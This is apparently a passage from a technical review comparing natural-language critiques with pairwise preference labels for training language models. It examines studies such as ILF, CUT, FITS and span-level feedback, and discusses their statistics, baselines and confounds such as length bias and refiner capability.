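Chen and colleagues conclude that ILF is more sample-efficient than training on demonstrations alone, as they did in an earlier version of the work, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (2023). The claim doesn't extend to preference labels.

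Even the advantage over demonstrations is less certain than it appears from the table. With 100 test exercises, each figure in the first column could have a standard error of up to about 5 points, so ILF's 3-point lead over the annotators' own corrections may be due to chance. The 14-point lead over the reference solutions is more convincing, but critiques may not be the main reason for it. The reference solutions included more programs to which CodeGen-Mono assigned very low probability, and the researchers suggest that the model learned more easily from refinements because they resembled its own code.

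The number of critiques also depends on which ones are counted. The researchers report 122, counting the 44 that trained the refiner and the 78 that led to a usable program. But the refiner also received critiques for the 50 exercises it failed to solve, which brings the total to 172. Annotators also supplied 44 corrected programs, and automated tests, which a summarization project would not have, removed every refinement that didn't work.

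There is good evidence that the refiner used the content of the critiques. Before training, it produced at least one correct program in ten attempts for 13.8% of exercises when it received the right critique, but for only 4.0% when the researchers shuffled the critiques between exercises. The trained refiner succeeded less often as the number of bugs described in the critique increased, so longer critiques were not always better.

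InstructGPT's critiques were less accurate than the human ones and covered fewer bugs. Using them on up to 200 exercises didn't match ILF, but InstructGPT also wrote the refinements, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the critiques.

### A model that revises answers

In *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, Jin, Mehri and colleagues at Amazon (2023) fine-tuned Falcon-40B-Instruct, an openly available model, to critique and revise responses to prompts. For training data, they collected responses to 1,000 prompts, about a quarter written by people and the rest by fairly weak models. Annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, listed its strengths and weaknesses, and wrote an improved version.

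They tested this model by having it revise ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The revised answers had a win rate over the originals of 56.6% after one round, 61.9% after two and 65.9% after five. Human judges also preferred the first-round revisions, with a win rate of 58.2%.

These win rates measure how well the reviser works at the time of use, not whether any model gives a better first answer. ChatGPT itself learned nothing from the critiques. Every improved answer requires a new critique and a new revision, and the 65.9% result requires five of each. ILF needs critiques only during training, and the finished model answers in a single step. Win rates from the two designs therefore can't be compared directly.

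With only 80 questions, the standard error is up to 5.6 points. The first-round result is a little more than one standard error above 50%, while the fifth-round result is almost three. The choice of GPT-4 as judge may also matter. When Jin and colleagues examined the revisions that lost, they found that GPT-4 tended to penalize answers that had become shorter or less structured, so a reviser could win some comparisons just by adding detail. The reviser also did poorly on coding, mathematics, rough numerical estimates and writing, and the training prompts had included no examples of the first three.

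The study's most useful result here comes from comparing three kinds of training data on 486 test prompts. One model was trained only on prompts and improved responses. A second was also trained on the original responses, and a third was trained on all of these plus the critiques. Human judges preferred the second model to the first 58.5% of the time and the third to the first 64.0% of the time. The third model beat the second 54.0% of the time with human judges and 56.9% with GPT-4 as the judge.

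Most of the benefit therefore came from showing the model an original response followed by a better one, and the critique added less. The two responses also form a preference pair, although here a person wrote the better one. The second model is the study's closest equivalent to a model trained on comparisons, and it did only slightly worse than the model trained with critiques.

The value of the 1,000 records also depended on the model that learned from them. With 800 records, a 40-billion-parameter model's revisions had a win rate of 81.6% over its original answers, compared with 74.7% for a 20-billion-parameter model and 65.0% for a 6-billion-parameter model. In general, quality improved quickly up to 600 records and levelled off from about 800.

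### One set of critiques, five methods

*Reasons to Reject?* (Xu, Cai and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that the training method matters as much as the number of critiques. The researchers tested several ways of training on 1,317 critiques from the existing Shepherd dataset, including a new method called contrastive unlikelihood training (CUT).

CUT uses the critique to find the faulty words in a response. The model calculates the probability of each token in the response twice, once after reading the real critique and once after reading fake praise. Suppose a response has "a" where it should have a capital letter, and the critique points this out. The model will consider the lowercase letter much more likely if it expects a response with that fault than if it expects a response that deserves praise. CUT flags a token as inappropriate when

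p(token | prompt, critique) > λ · p(token | prompt, praise),

where λ controls how large the gap must be. Let p be the token's probability given the prompt alone. For ordinary tokens, training reduces −log p, which makes them more probable. For flagged tokens, it reduces −w · log(1 − p), which makes them less probable. The weight w is larger for tokens that the critique makes especially likely. A second part of the loss trains the model to produce the flawed response when it has the critique as part of its input, so that it learns to distinguish good responses from bad ones.

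Unlike ILF, this method doesn't require a refiner. The critique affects training directly, and the model can learn what to avoid as well as what to imitate.

The researchers trained two 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 models, a base model and a chat model that already followed instructions. They measured win rates against DaVinci003, an older OpenAI model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Use of the 1,317 critiques | Base model | Chat model |
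|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 81.1% |
| Fine-tuning on refinements (ILF) | 4.0% | 79.3% |
| Direct preference optimization, with the refinement preferred to the original | 3.1% | 83.2% |
| Predicting the response, then the critique | 7.1% | 33.2% |
| Predicting the response from the prompt and critique | 10.2% | 36.7% |
| CUT | 61.1% | 90.7% |

With the base model, the same critiques produced win rates from 3% to 61%, depending on the method. With the chat model, three of the five methods made performance worse. The label efficiency of critiques therefore depends partly on the algorithm, and an exchange rate between critiques and preference labels measured with one algorithm may not apply to another. ILF did poorly with the base model because that model had to write its own refinements and was bad at following instructions, so the result doesn't show that ILF would fail with a capable refiner.

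CUT seems to benefit from critiques in important part because they show where the fault is. When the researchers penalized every token in a flawed response instead of only the flagged ones, training failed to converge. This algorithm needed more than a verdict that the response was bad, though other algorithms can use such verdicts.

CUT helped less when the starting model was already strong. It raised the win rate of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 chat model from 71.4% to 86.9%, but raised the 70-billion-parameter version's only from 92.7% to 93.0%. The small gain could mean that the larger model had less to learn from these critiques, or that its win rate on the benchmark had little room to rise.

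Xu, Cai and colleagues also compared CUT with direct preference optimization, using GPT-4 for the critiques and for the scores from which they derived preference labels. With 1,000 instructions and four responses to each, CUT scored 38 points higher with one starting model and 23 higher with the other. But CUT had 4,000 critiques, one per response, while direct preference optimization could have up to 6,000 preference pairs, six per instruction.

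The labels may also have differed in quality. CUT had performed worse with the dataset's original critiques, which tended to praise the responses, so the researchers asked GPT-4 for new critiques that focused on faults, but they didn't collect new scores. They caution that a fair comparison is difficult. Because none of the labels came from people, the result also can't establish how many human preference labels one human-written critique could replace.

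### What a preference group would have added

These studies show that a few dozen to about a thousand critiques can be enough to improve a model substantially, given a suitable algorithm and, for methods that use refinements, a capable refiner. Jin and colleagues also infer that models learn more easily from detailed critiques than from pairwise comparisons, but their results don't show this because they didn't train any group on comparisons. Matching the gain from their 1,000 critiques might have taken 10,000 comparisons or only 500.

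Developers usually collect many comparisons, but that does not show that comparisons need large samples. The 2022 control gained 25 points over GPT-3 from only 100 summaries, with no human judgments. Scheurer and colleagues could easily have added a preference group to that experiment by having InstructGPT write two summaries of each post and fine-tuning GPT-3 on the one an annotator preferred. That group would have had the same benefit of imitating InstructGPT, plus whatever 100 preference labels could add. The critique group would have needed to beat this group, not just the control, to support the claim that critiques improve a model more per label.

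## Head-to-head experiments with human annotators

Only a few studies have trained some models on human-written critiques and others on human pairwise preference labels. The most thorough is the 2023 summarization experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which preference labels did better than critiques. Few later experiments have matched its design.

### One annotator, three labels

FeedME, the instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, wrote three summaries of each of 5,000 Reddit posts. An annotator chose the better of the first two, criticized the third, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The same person did all three tasks for a given post, so neither method had the advantage of more careful annotators. Thirty-one annotators worked on the study, and collecting the data and later judging the models cost about $40,000.

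The order of the tasks may have improved the critiques a little. Before criticizing a summary, annotators had read the post and compared two other summaries of it, so they had a good idea of what a summary could include. They were told to name only the most important shortcoming, but this probably left out little important feedback, since they reported that 92% of their critiques covered everything important.

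The researchers trained models on the labels from 100, 1,000 and 5,000 posts. For the critique group, they used ILF to train GPT-3, with FeedME as the refiner. For the preference group, they trained a reward model based on OPT-13B, an openly available 13-billion-parameter language model. FeedME then wrote 64 summaries of each test post, and the reward model picked the best. They chose this method because it is often competitive with reinforcement learning.

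This reward model learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a summary was excellent. The correct answer was "yes" for the preferred summary in each pair and "no" for the other. The model predicted 73.4% of held-out preferences, compared with 71.8% for a version trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss, a difference well within the margin of error.

Judges ranked the summaries of 698 test posts in two separate evaluations. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries for models trained on data from all 5,000 posts.

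| Method | First evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| FeedME without further training | 22.5 ± 1.6% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FeedME's original summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7% | not included |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on the annotators' ideal summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7% | 35.4 ± 1.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7% | 36.0 ± 1.8% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned to write a critique and then a refinement | not included | 26.1 ± 1.7% |
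| Best-of-64 sampling from FeedME | higher than all of the above | 45.1 ± 1.9% |
| Best-of-64 sampling from the ILF model | not included | 50.8 ± 1.9% |

Best-of-64 sampling beat every fine-tuned model at all three sample sizes in the first evaluation. In the second, it beat ILF by 9 points, or about three and a half standard errors. For these two procedures, fewer than 5,000 comparisons would have matched 5,000 critiques, so the exchange rate k was below 1. Critiques also took annotators about three times as long as comparisons, which made their disadvantage per minute of annotator time even larger.

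The win rates in the two columns aren't directly comparable. The ILF summaries were identical in both evaluations, yet their win rate rose by almost 5 points. The win rate of the model trained on ideal summaries rose by 6.5 points. The researchers attribute these increases to the different sets of competing summaries and to noise in the judgments. Subtracting ILF's 31.3% from the combined method's 50.8% would therefore exaggerate the benefit of combining the labels.

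Scheurer and colleagues emphasize that ILF outperformed training on human-written summaries, which surprised them because the human summaries were better than the refiner's. With 5,000 samples, however, ILF led by 2.4 points in the first evaluation, about one standard error, and by 0.6 points in the second. It is safer to conclude that 5,000 critiques were about as useful as 5,000 human-written summaries. That is still a respectable result for ILF, but it compares critiques with demonstrations, not with preference labels.

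### Unequal conditions

The preference-based system had a large advantage in testing because it generated 64 summaries for every post and scored them all with a reward model, whereas the ILF model generated one. At up to 48 tokens per summary, the preference-based system generated as many as 3,072 tokens and ran the reward model 64 times for each summary a reader would see.

A rough calculation shows how much the extra samples matter. Suppose the reward model's scores and the true quality of the summaries follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The reward model then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

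1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

and the summary with the highest of 64 scores is on average about 2.34ρ standard deviations better than a typical one. An accuracy of 73.4% corresponds to a ρ of 0.67 and a gain of about 1.6 standard deviations. If the system wrote only four summaries, the gain would fall to 0.7, and if it wrote one, the reward model would make no difference at all. The same 5,000 comparisons can therefore look very valuable or worthless, depending on how much computation the developer spends at the time of use.

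The preference group also started with a better model, since best-of-64 sampling used FeedME directly while ILF had to begin with plain GPT-3. This probably mattered most with 100 labels, when the ILF model still did worse than FeedME. The reward model was then right only 53.4% of the time, which by the same calculation gives a gain of a quarter of a standard deviation, so much of the preference group's lead at that size may have come from FeedME. With 5,000 samples the disadvantage had largely disappeared, since GPT-3 did better than FeedME after merely imitating FeedME's summaries.

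The training settings also put ILF at a disadvantage. For ILF, the researchers reused the settings for human-written summaries to avoid favouring their own method, but they tuned the reward model on preference data and compared several designs before choosing one.

Other differences favoured the critiques. The refiner that used them had 175 billion parameters and could also make improvements of its own, while the reward model had only 13 billion parameters. The difference in size probably did not matter much, because a reward model based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 predicted 74.2% of preferences, less than one percentage point more than the smaller model.

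The comparisons were also unusually well suited to training the reward model, because they covered summaries by the same model it would later have to judge. When the researchers trained the same kind of reward model on 90,000 comparisons from the older dataset by Stiennon and colleagues, it predicted only 68.6% of the new preferences. Training on about 1,000 of the new comparisons gave almost the same accuracy. An estimate from this study of how many comparisons a written critique is worth might therefore not apply to a developer who reuses old preference data.

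Length may have affected both groups' results. In a separate test of ways to choose among refinements, the longest refinement beat a random one 65.0 ± 2.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the trained reward model's choice and 56.0% for the choice made by ILF's own selection procedure. FeedME's original summaries averaged 29 tokens and the human-written ones 41, so a method could gain just by using more of the 48 tokens available. The win rates in the table are not corrected for length.

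### Combining the two labels

The best method in the study used the reward model to choose among 64 summaries generated by the ILF model. Its win rate against human-written summaries was 50.8%, or about even. This was 5.7 percentage points higher than best-of-64 sampling from FeedME, a difference of about two standard errors. Scheurer and colleagues conclude that critiques and comparisons each provide valuable information, and that their benefits add up.

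The benefits of ILF and reward-model selection seem to add up in part. ILF led FeedME by 8.8 points in the first evaluation, when each generated a single summary, and by 5.7 points in the second, when the reward model chose from 64 summaries by each. If the two evaluations are roughly comparable, about two thirds of ILF's advantage remained after selection.

The combined method used 5,000 critiques and 5,000 comparisons, but the study had no group with 10,000 comparisons. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 comparisons had raised the reward model's accuracy by 6 points, so another 5,000 might have raised it further. The result therefore doesn't show that a developer who already has 5,000 comparisons should spend the next part of the budget on critiques.

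The experiment also can't show that critiques were necessary. Fine-tuning on the annotators' ideal summaries produced a model almost as good as ILF's, and choosing the best of 64 summaries from that model might have worked just as well. The experiment does establish that fine-tuning and selection complement each other. Fine-tuning improves the typical summary, and selection then picks a good one from those the model writes.

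### Marked passages with reasons

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reported better results from detailed feedback than from ordinary comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two answers to each of a set of demanding questions, using a source document such as a news article or a restaurant review.

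In a pilot study, three annotators marked passages they liked or disliked and explained each one in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one, such as "It's too wordy". Four new annotators then marked passages in the main set of answers and ticked the reasons that applied. They could also add a comment. After marking both answers, they chose the better one. The data contain 1,303 disliked passages across 277 answers, or 4.7 per answer.

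The same Llama model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time from beginning to end. If a step changed more than one passage, the researchers discarded the sequence and had the model try again. They compared several ways of turning this material into training data:

- ordinary pairs, in which an annotator preferred one of the model's two answers;
- first edits, which pair the original answer with a version that fixes only the first disliked passage;
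- full rewrites, which pair the original with the final version;
- stepwise edits, which pair each version with the next one in the sequence.

They also trained a model to imitate the final versions, as in ILF. The table gives each model's Elo rating, first from human judges and then from a language model judge.

| Training data | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of full rewrites | 1377 | 1353 |
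| 277 ordinary pairs | 1465 | 1376 |
| 277 first edits | 1525 | 1435 |
| 277 full rewrites | 1612 | 1617 |
| 277 stepwise edits | 1620 | 1602 |
| All 1,303 stepwise edits | 1634 | 1629 |

Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale. A model that leads by D points should win with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). The full rewrites led ordinary pairs by 147 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 70%, and the stepwise edits led them by 169 points, which corresponds to 73%.

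These estimates are imprecise because the human judges made only 263 comparisons, spread over seven models and 40 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the lead of stepwise edits over ordinary pairs runs from 4 to 247 points, or a win rate of 51% to 81%. The advantage is probably real, but it could be negligible. The model judge made 2,898 comparisons on 138 questions, which narrowed the interval for the win rate to 77% to 84%. However, this is only a more precise estimate of the model judge's preferences, which people might not share.

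Neither set of ratings measures whether the new model avoids the faults that annotators marked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* reports a bias against feedback-based revisions. If the model judge had this bias, its ratings would understate the value of the annotators' marks.

The comparison between groups is also not quite fair. Before training on first edits, full rewrites or stepwise edits, the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the full rewrites. They skipped this step for ordinary pairs because a developer who collected only comparisons would have no rewrites to imitate. Imitation alone didn't improve the model, which was rated 1377 afterwards against 1383 for the untrained model, so it can't directly explain the lead. But it could have made the later training more effective. Training on ordinary pairs after the same imitation stage would have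 shown whether it did, and so would fine-tuning on the preferred answers before using the ordinary pairs.

Training the model to imitate the full rewrites had almost no effect on its rating, but the rewrites improved the rating by over 200 points when the training data also marked the original answers as worse. Xu, Cai and colleagues also found that the same critiques were far more useful with some algorithms than with others. CH-Wang and colleagues tried four loss functions for each type of pair and kept the best. Ordinary direct preference optimization worked best for the ordinary pairs, but it sometimes ruined the model when used on stepwise edits.

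Deriving more pairs from the same feedback made little difference. A random selection of 277 stepwise edits did about as well as all 1,303, and both did about as well as full rewrites. First edits were rated lower, even though they also changed one passage at a time. They always fixed the earliest fault, so they may have given the model less variety to learn from, but the human ratings are too imprecise to confirm this.

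The annotators' effort per training pair wasn't equal either. An ordinary pair required one choice, whereas a full rewrite relied on several marked passages, with almost four ticked reasons each. Marking the passages added only 9% to the time for a comparison, so the difference in effort is smaller when measured in minutes than in labels. The marking may also have improved the ordinary pairs, because the annotators had examined both answers closely before choosing between them. Their choices still agreed only moderately, and they almost never marked exactly the same passages for the same reasons. The researchers don't regard these differences as error, since an annotator might well agree with another's complaint.

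The experiment is limited as evidence about written critiques because most of the feedback contained no writing. A mark and a ticked box can show that a sentence lacks detail, but not which detail to add. In this task, the model could look for that detail in the source document. Without such a source, a written critique might be much more useful than a ticked box, or the refiner might fail with both. The experiment supports asking people where an answer goes wrong and why, but it can't show how much free text would add.

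### Comments on a chatbot's replies

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) collected free-text feedback from paid workers who chatted with early chatbots that could search the internet. After each reply, the worker said whether it was satisfactory. If it wasn't, the worker described the problem in free text and then chose whether the chatbot needed a better search query, needed to use the search results better, or had some other fault. Depending on this choice, the worker supplied a better query, selected the relevant search result, or wrote a better reply. The resulting dataset, FITS, contains more than 14,000 conversations.

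The satisfactory/unsatisfactory label rates a single reply instead of comparing two, so this study can't establish how many pairwise preference labels a written critique is worth. It does show how free text compares with another very simple judgment from the same people.

Xu, Ung and colleagues used the ratings in several ways. In reranking, a small reward model learned to predict the rating and chose among the chatbot's candidate replies, as in best-of-N sampling. Another method, DIRECTOR, adds a second output to the language model that estimates whether each possible next token would lead towards a satisfactory reply. The system combines that estimate with the token's ordinary probability. The researchers used the free text much more crudely, training the chatbot to reproduce the worker's comment after reading the conversation, with a special marker to distinguish it from a normal reply.

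New workers then talked to the trained chatbots. The table gives the percentage of replies they found good for BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, each with about 3 billion parameters.

| Feedback used for training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Ratings, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
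| Corrections to each step, including searches | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each step and ratings, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Free text and ratings were about equally useful for BlenderBot 2, but ratings were more useful for SeeKeR. SeeKeR's 2-point gain from free text was its only gain that wasn't statistically significant. Free text also slightly lowered SeeKeR's score on an automatic measure of overlap with good replies, on both test sets.

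Workers also scored each whole conversation from 1 to 5, and the models trained on free-text comments scored highest. BlenderBot 2 scored 3.22 after training on comments and 3.07 after training on ratings with DIRECTOR, compared with 3.09 before. For SeeKeR, the scores were 3.55, 3.48 and 3.52 in the same order. The differences are small, but they suggest that a higher share of acceptable replies doesn't always mean a better conversation.

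In the first round of training data, workers rated about 38,500 replies and wrote comments only on the roughly 18,700 they found unsatisfactory. BlenderBot 2 therefore made a similar gain from about half as many comments as ratings. SeeKeR improved more with ratings, but this could be partly because there were more of them.

The training method probably limited how much the comments helped. Learning to say "that's not what I asked" doesn't directly teach a chatbot what it should have said. Xu, Ung and colleagues give much the same explanation for why corrected replies did better, and they mention the 2022 work by Scheurer and colleagues as a possible improvement. Learning to write critiques also had little benefit in the later summarization experiment. GPT-3 scored 10 points lower when trained to write the critique and then the refinement than when trained to write the refinement alone.

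The dialogue study also tested a way to avoid sampling many replies at the time of use. The researchers used the reward model to choose the best candidate replies for conversations in the training set, then fine-tuned BlenderBot 2 to produce them. The fine-tuned model gave 36.4% good replies, almost the same as with reranking, but the overall conversation rating fell to 2.83. A similar group in the summarization experiment would have allowed a comparison of critiques and preference labels with one summary each.

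### Criteria in the annotator's own words

The closest experiment from 2026 is in robotics. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare two recordings of a robot on criteria that they could name themselves. In a task that involved moving toast with a spatula, someone might prefer one attempt for hygiene and the other for not dropping the toast. A single overall preference would hide this conflict. Annotators write only the name of a criterion, which is much less than a critique, but it lets them say what they are judging.

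The reward model takes a recording and the name of a criterion as input, and learns a separate score for each criterion using the Bradley-Terry loss. The robot's control system then learns to score well on all the criteria. A comparison group used the same type of control system but learned from single overall preferences. Across four tasks on a real robot, with 20 attempts per task, the new method's average success rate was 38 percentage points higher than that of the next best method.

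The simulated tasks are more informative about label efficiency because the researchers included two versions of the comparison group, one with the same number of pairs of recordings as the new method and one with the same number of individual judgments. These numbers differ because one pair can produce many judgments under the new method. For the toast task, annotators made 1,477 judgments on 295 pairs, or about five per pair.

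| Labels | Moving objects: success rate | Placing a nut: throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preferences, equal number of pairs | 0.73 ± 0.04 | 0.67 ± 0.08 |
| Overall preferences, equal number of judgments | 0.79 ± 0.06 | 0.73 ± 0.05 |
| Preferences on named criteria | 0.84 ± 0.09 | 1.19 ± 0.01 |

When the robot had to move objects into containers, giving the comparison group an equal number of judgments halved the gap to 5 points, which is well within the margin of error. Much of the apparent advantage may have come from having more labels.

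In the second task, separate scores for speed and position had a clear advantage over overall preferences, even with equal numbers of judgments. The robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the initial demonstrations were fast only for the left-hand peg. With separate scores, it learned to combine speed and position and became faster on the right than any demonstration, which it didn't do with overall preferences. Torne and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the separate scores and a control system that can use them, so the benefit again depends on the training method as well as the labels.

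Language model developers sometimes collect the data for a similar test without running it. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators compared pairs of long research reports and wrote one to three sentences on the main reason for each choice. The researchers trained only on the preferences and kept the written reasons for quality control. They could have measured what the reasons add by training a second model on both the preferences and the reasons.

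## Ablations: what else differs between the two methods

The labels are only one possible reason why a model trained on critiques does better or worse than one trained on comparisons. ILF adds a refiner that can improve text without a critique, while a preference-based method depends on which pairs people compare and how well a reward model learns from them. Judges may favour longer outputs, and win rates also depend on the baseline. Researchers have measured several of these effects separately, and some are larger than the effect of the critique.

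### What a refiner does without a critique

In both studies, Scheurer and colleagues had the refiner rewrite summaries with and without the critique. The table gives win rates over the original summaries and, for the 2023 study, how often the new summary fixed the most important fault named in the critique.

| New summary | Win rate, 2022 | Win rate, 2023 | Main fault fixed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
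| Refinement without a critique | 50.3 ± 2.6% | 59.4 ± 2.1% | 30.8 ± 2.1% |
| Refinement with a critique | 60.5 ± 3.0% | 63.9 ± 2.0% | 49.6 ± 2.2% |
| Best of several refinements with a critique | 67.0 ± 3.1% | 69.1 ± 1.9% | 57.4 ± 2.2% |
| Human-written summary | 60.8 ± 3.4% | 83.2 ± 1.7% | 74.0 ± 1.9% |

An unchanged summary would have a win rate of 50%, so the full procedure gained 19.1 points in 2023. Rewriting without a critique added 9.4 of those points, the critique added 4.5, and selecting the best refinement added 5.2. By this calculation, the critique accounts for about 24% of the gain. Converting the win rates to Bradley-Terry scores gives the same share.

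The true share could be higher because the selection step may also depend on the critique. Scheurer and colleagues describe asking the selecting model whether a refinement incorporates the feedback. If selection would achieve nothing without a critique, the critique's share would rise to 51%. The study didn't test selection among refinements written without critiques, so its results don't show how much selection depends on them. The 4.5-point difference is also only about one and a half standard errors, if the two win rates are independent.

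The critiques had a much clearer effect on the content of the summaries. Showing the refiner the critique raised the share of summaries with the main fault fixed by 18.8 points, about six standard errors. The refiner still failed to fix that fault half the time, and it would have fixed many of the others without the critique. Every 100 critiques led to only about 19 additional fixes, or 27 with selection, but all 100 count as labels in an exchange rate calculation.

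Human-written summaries avoided the main fault most often. Their writers didn't receive the critique as an instruction, but they had written it themselves before writing the ideal summary of the same post.

The critique accounted for more of the gain in 2022, when it added 10.2 of the 17.0 points, or 60%. The refiner was the same model in both years and had a similar win rate with a critique, but it did better without one in 2023. Scheurer and colleagues note that in 2022 the refiner often returned an exact copy of the original summary when it had no critique, which counted as a tie. Differences in prompts or sampling settings between the two studies could explain the change. A critique can therefore seem much less valuable just because the refiner does better without one.

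The 2022 study's results are compatible with critiques being more useful for bad drafts, but they don't establish that criticizing a good draft does harm. When judges ranked the original summary fourth out of five, refinements with a critique beat it 83.0% of the time, compared with 49.0% for refinements without one. When the original ranked second, the figures were 7.8% and 31.3%. Much of this pattern is arithmetic, because the refinements were among the other four summaries in the ranking, and only one of them could rank above an original in second place. The refiner without a critique also produced exact copies of the original, which kept its win rate closer to 50% in both cases.

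### How capable the refiner has to be

How many comparisons a critique was worth depended on the size of the available models. In the word-removal test, only the largest models followed a critique with any regularity, and Scheurer and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the test in 2023. Much smaller models could learn from comparisons. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters predicted 69.6% of held-out preferences after training on 5,000 comparisons, not far below the 13-billion-parameter version's 73.4%. At that time, a developer with only small models could have used comparisons but would have gained little from critiques.

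Small models have since become much better at acting on feedback. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* tested this by planting errors in good answers to difficult questions. One error made a database command delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then revised the faulty answers with and without feedback on the error, and also revised answers that real users had complained about.

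| Refiner and type of fault | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% | 90% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints | 70% | 89% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B, real complaints | 26% | 53% | 49% |

Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, used feedback well and gained more from it than the stronger Gemini 3 Flash did. A refiner must be capable enough to act on a critique, but a very capable one may need the critique less because it can find the fault itself. The 90% figure probably overstates this ability, since Gemini 3 Flash had also planted the errors and may have recognized its own errors easily. Feedback could add more when the complaints were real.

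Even strong refiners don't use all the feedback they receive. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes this resistance in models as large as Claude 3.7 and Llama-4-Maverick, and rules out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning. In the same study, changing how the models sampled their answers brought only modest improvements.

### Whether the refiner or the critic matters more

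In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) used one model to write an answer, a second (the critic) to criticize it, and a third (the refiner) to revise it. They varied the size of the critic and the refiner separately, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, while keeping the other two models at 32 billion. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores in each case. The last column gives the average gain, across refiners of various sizes, from using the smallest critic instead of no critique.

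| Task | Range across refiner sizes | Range across critic sizes | Gain from the smallest critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 32.0 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Summarizing news | 23.4 | 8.0 | 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 13.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Making code faster | 50.0 | 4.0 | 11.1 |

The refiner's size mattered far more than the critic's, and a refiner that was too small could make the original answer worse. The critic's size also mattered least in the same comparison with Google's Gemma 3 models. Replacing the refiner may therefore change an exchange rate from an ILF experiment more than better critiques from the annotators would.

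Even the smallest critic, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, was useful. If a model that small can supply a helpful critique at almost no cost, "no critique" is too weak a baseline for studies of what a human critique adds. A better ablation would also include a group with critiques from a cheap model. All the critics in this experiment were models, so it can't show how much better a person's critique would be.

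### Placebo critiques and extra attempts

A critique adds text to the prompt and often gives the model another attempt. Either could change the result even if the critique's content were useless. Chen and colleagues tested for this by shuffling critiques between coding exercises, which greatly reduced the refiner's success.

*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) applied a similar test to training data. It compared three training sets built from about 10,000 problems, with the same wrong answers and corrected answers in each. One set had critiques that identified the actual error, another had real critiques of unrelated problems, and the third had the same generic remark for every problem. Any difference between the trained models must therefore come from the content of the critiques.

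On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the three models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7%. The model already scored 85.3% before training and the benchmark left almost no room for improvement, so the placebo test can't show whether relevant critiques help on this task.

*No More Stale Feedback* (2026) controlled for extra attempts in a study of software agents. After a first attempt at a task, the agent tried again either with or without a critique, under the same limit on generated text. Late in training on WebShop, a simulated online shop, a second attempt raised the reward by 0.23 points without a critique and 7.54 with one. Extra sampling therefore explains very little of the gain in that case. The critic was a model trained alongside the agent, so the result supports the use of critiques but doesn't measure the value of human ones.

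Scheurer and colleagues' refiner without a critique was a partial control for extra attempts, since it also got to write a second summary.

### Summary length

In the 2023 test of selection methods, choosing the longest refinement worked about as well as using a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons. Length is partly a legitimate sign of quality here, because most critiques asked for missing information, and including it usually takes more words. The judges' instructions also listed six qualities of a good summary roughly in order of importance, with coverage first and conciseness fifth. But a summary can become longer without fixing what the annotator complained about. In the first-date example, a refiner could ignore the critique, mention the cycling and the nerves, and still win.

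Suppose that judges prefer the longer of two otherwise equally good summaries 60% of the time, and that refinements are longer than the originals and beat them 65% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale, length would then contribute 0.41 of the refinements' 0.62 lead, or about two thirds of the apparent improvement. The remaining 0.21 corresponds to a win rate of only 55%.

Length bias can affect either type of label. A reward model can learn that annotators tend to choose longer summaries, and best-of-64 sampling then makes a long summary more likely to be selected. If the researchers had used the longest refinement for ILF, the critiques might have appeared more valuable even though the annotators provided no extra information.

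Statistically controlling for length can also mislead, because it removes some of the real benefit of better coverage. A more direct control would compare each refinement with one of the same length that the refiner wrote without a critique. The news-summary scores in the study of critic and refiner sizes need a similar check, because they are based on how many important sentences from a reference summary the model's summary covers.

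### What "human-level" means

Scheurer and colleagues reported roughly human-level summaries in both 2022 and 2023, but the human standard in 2023 was paid annotators' summaries, which were better than the Reddit users' summaries used in 2022.

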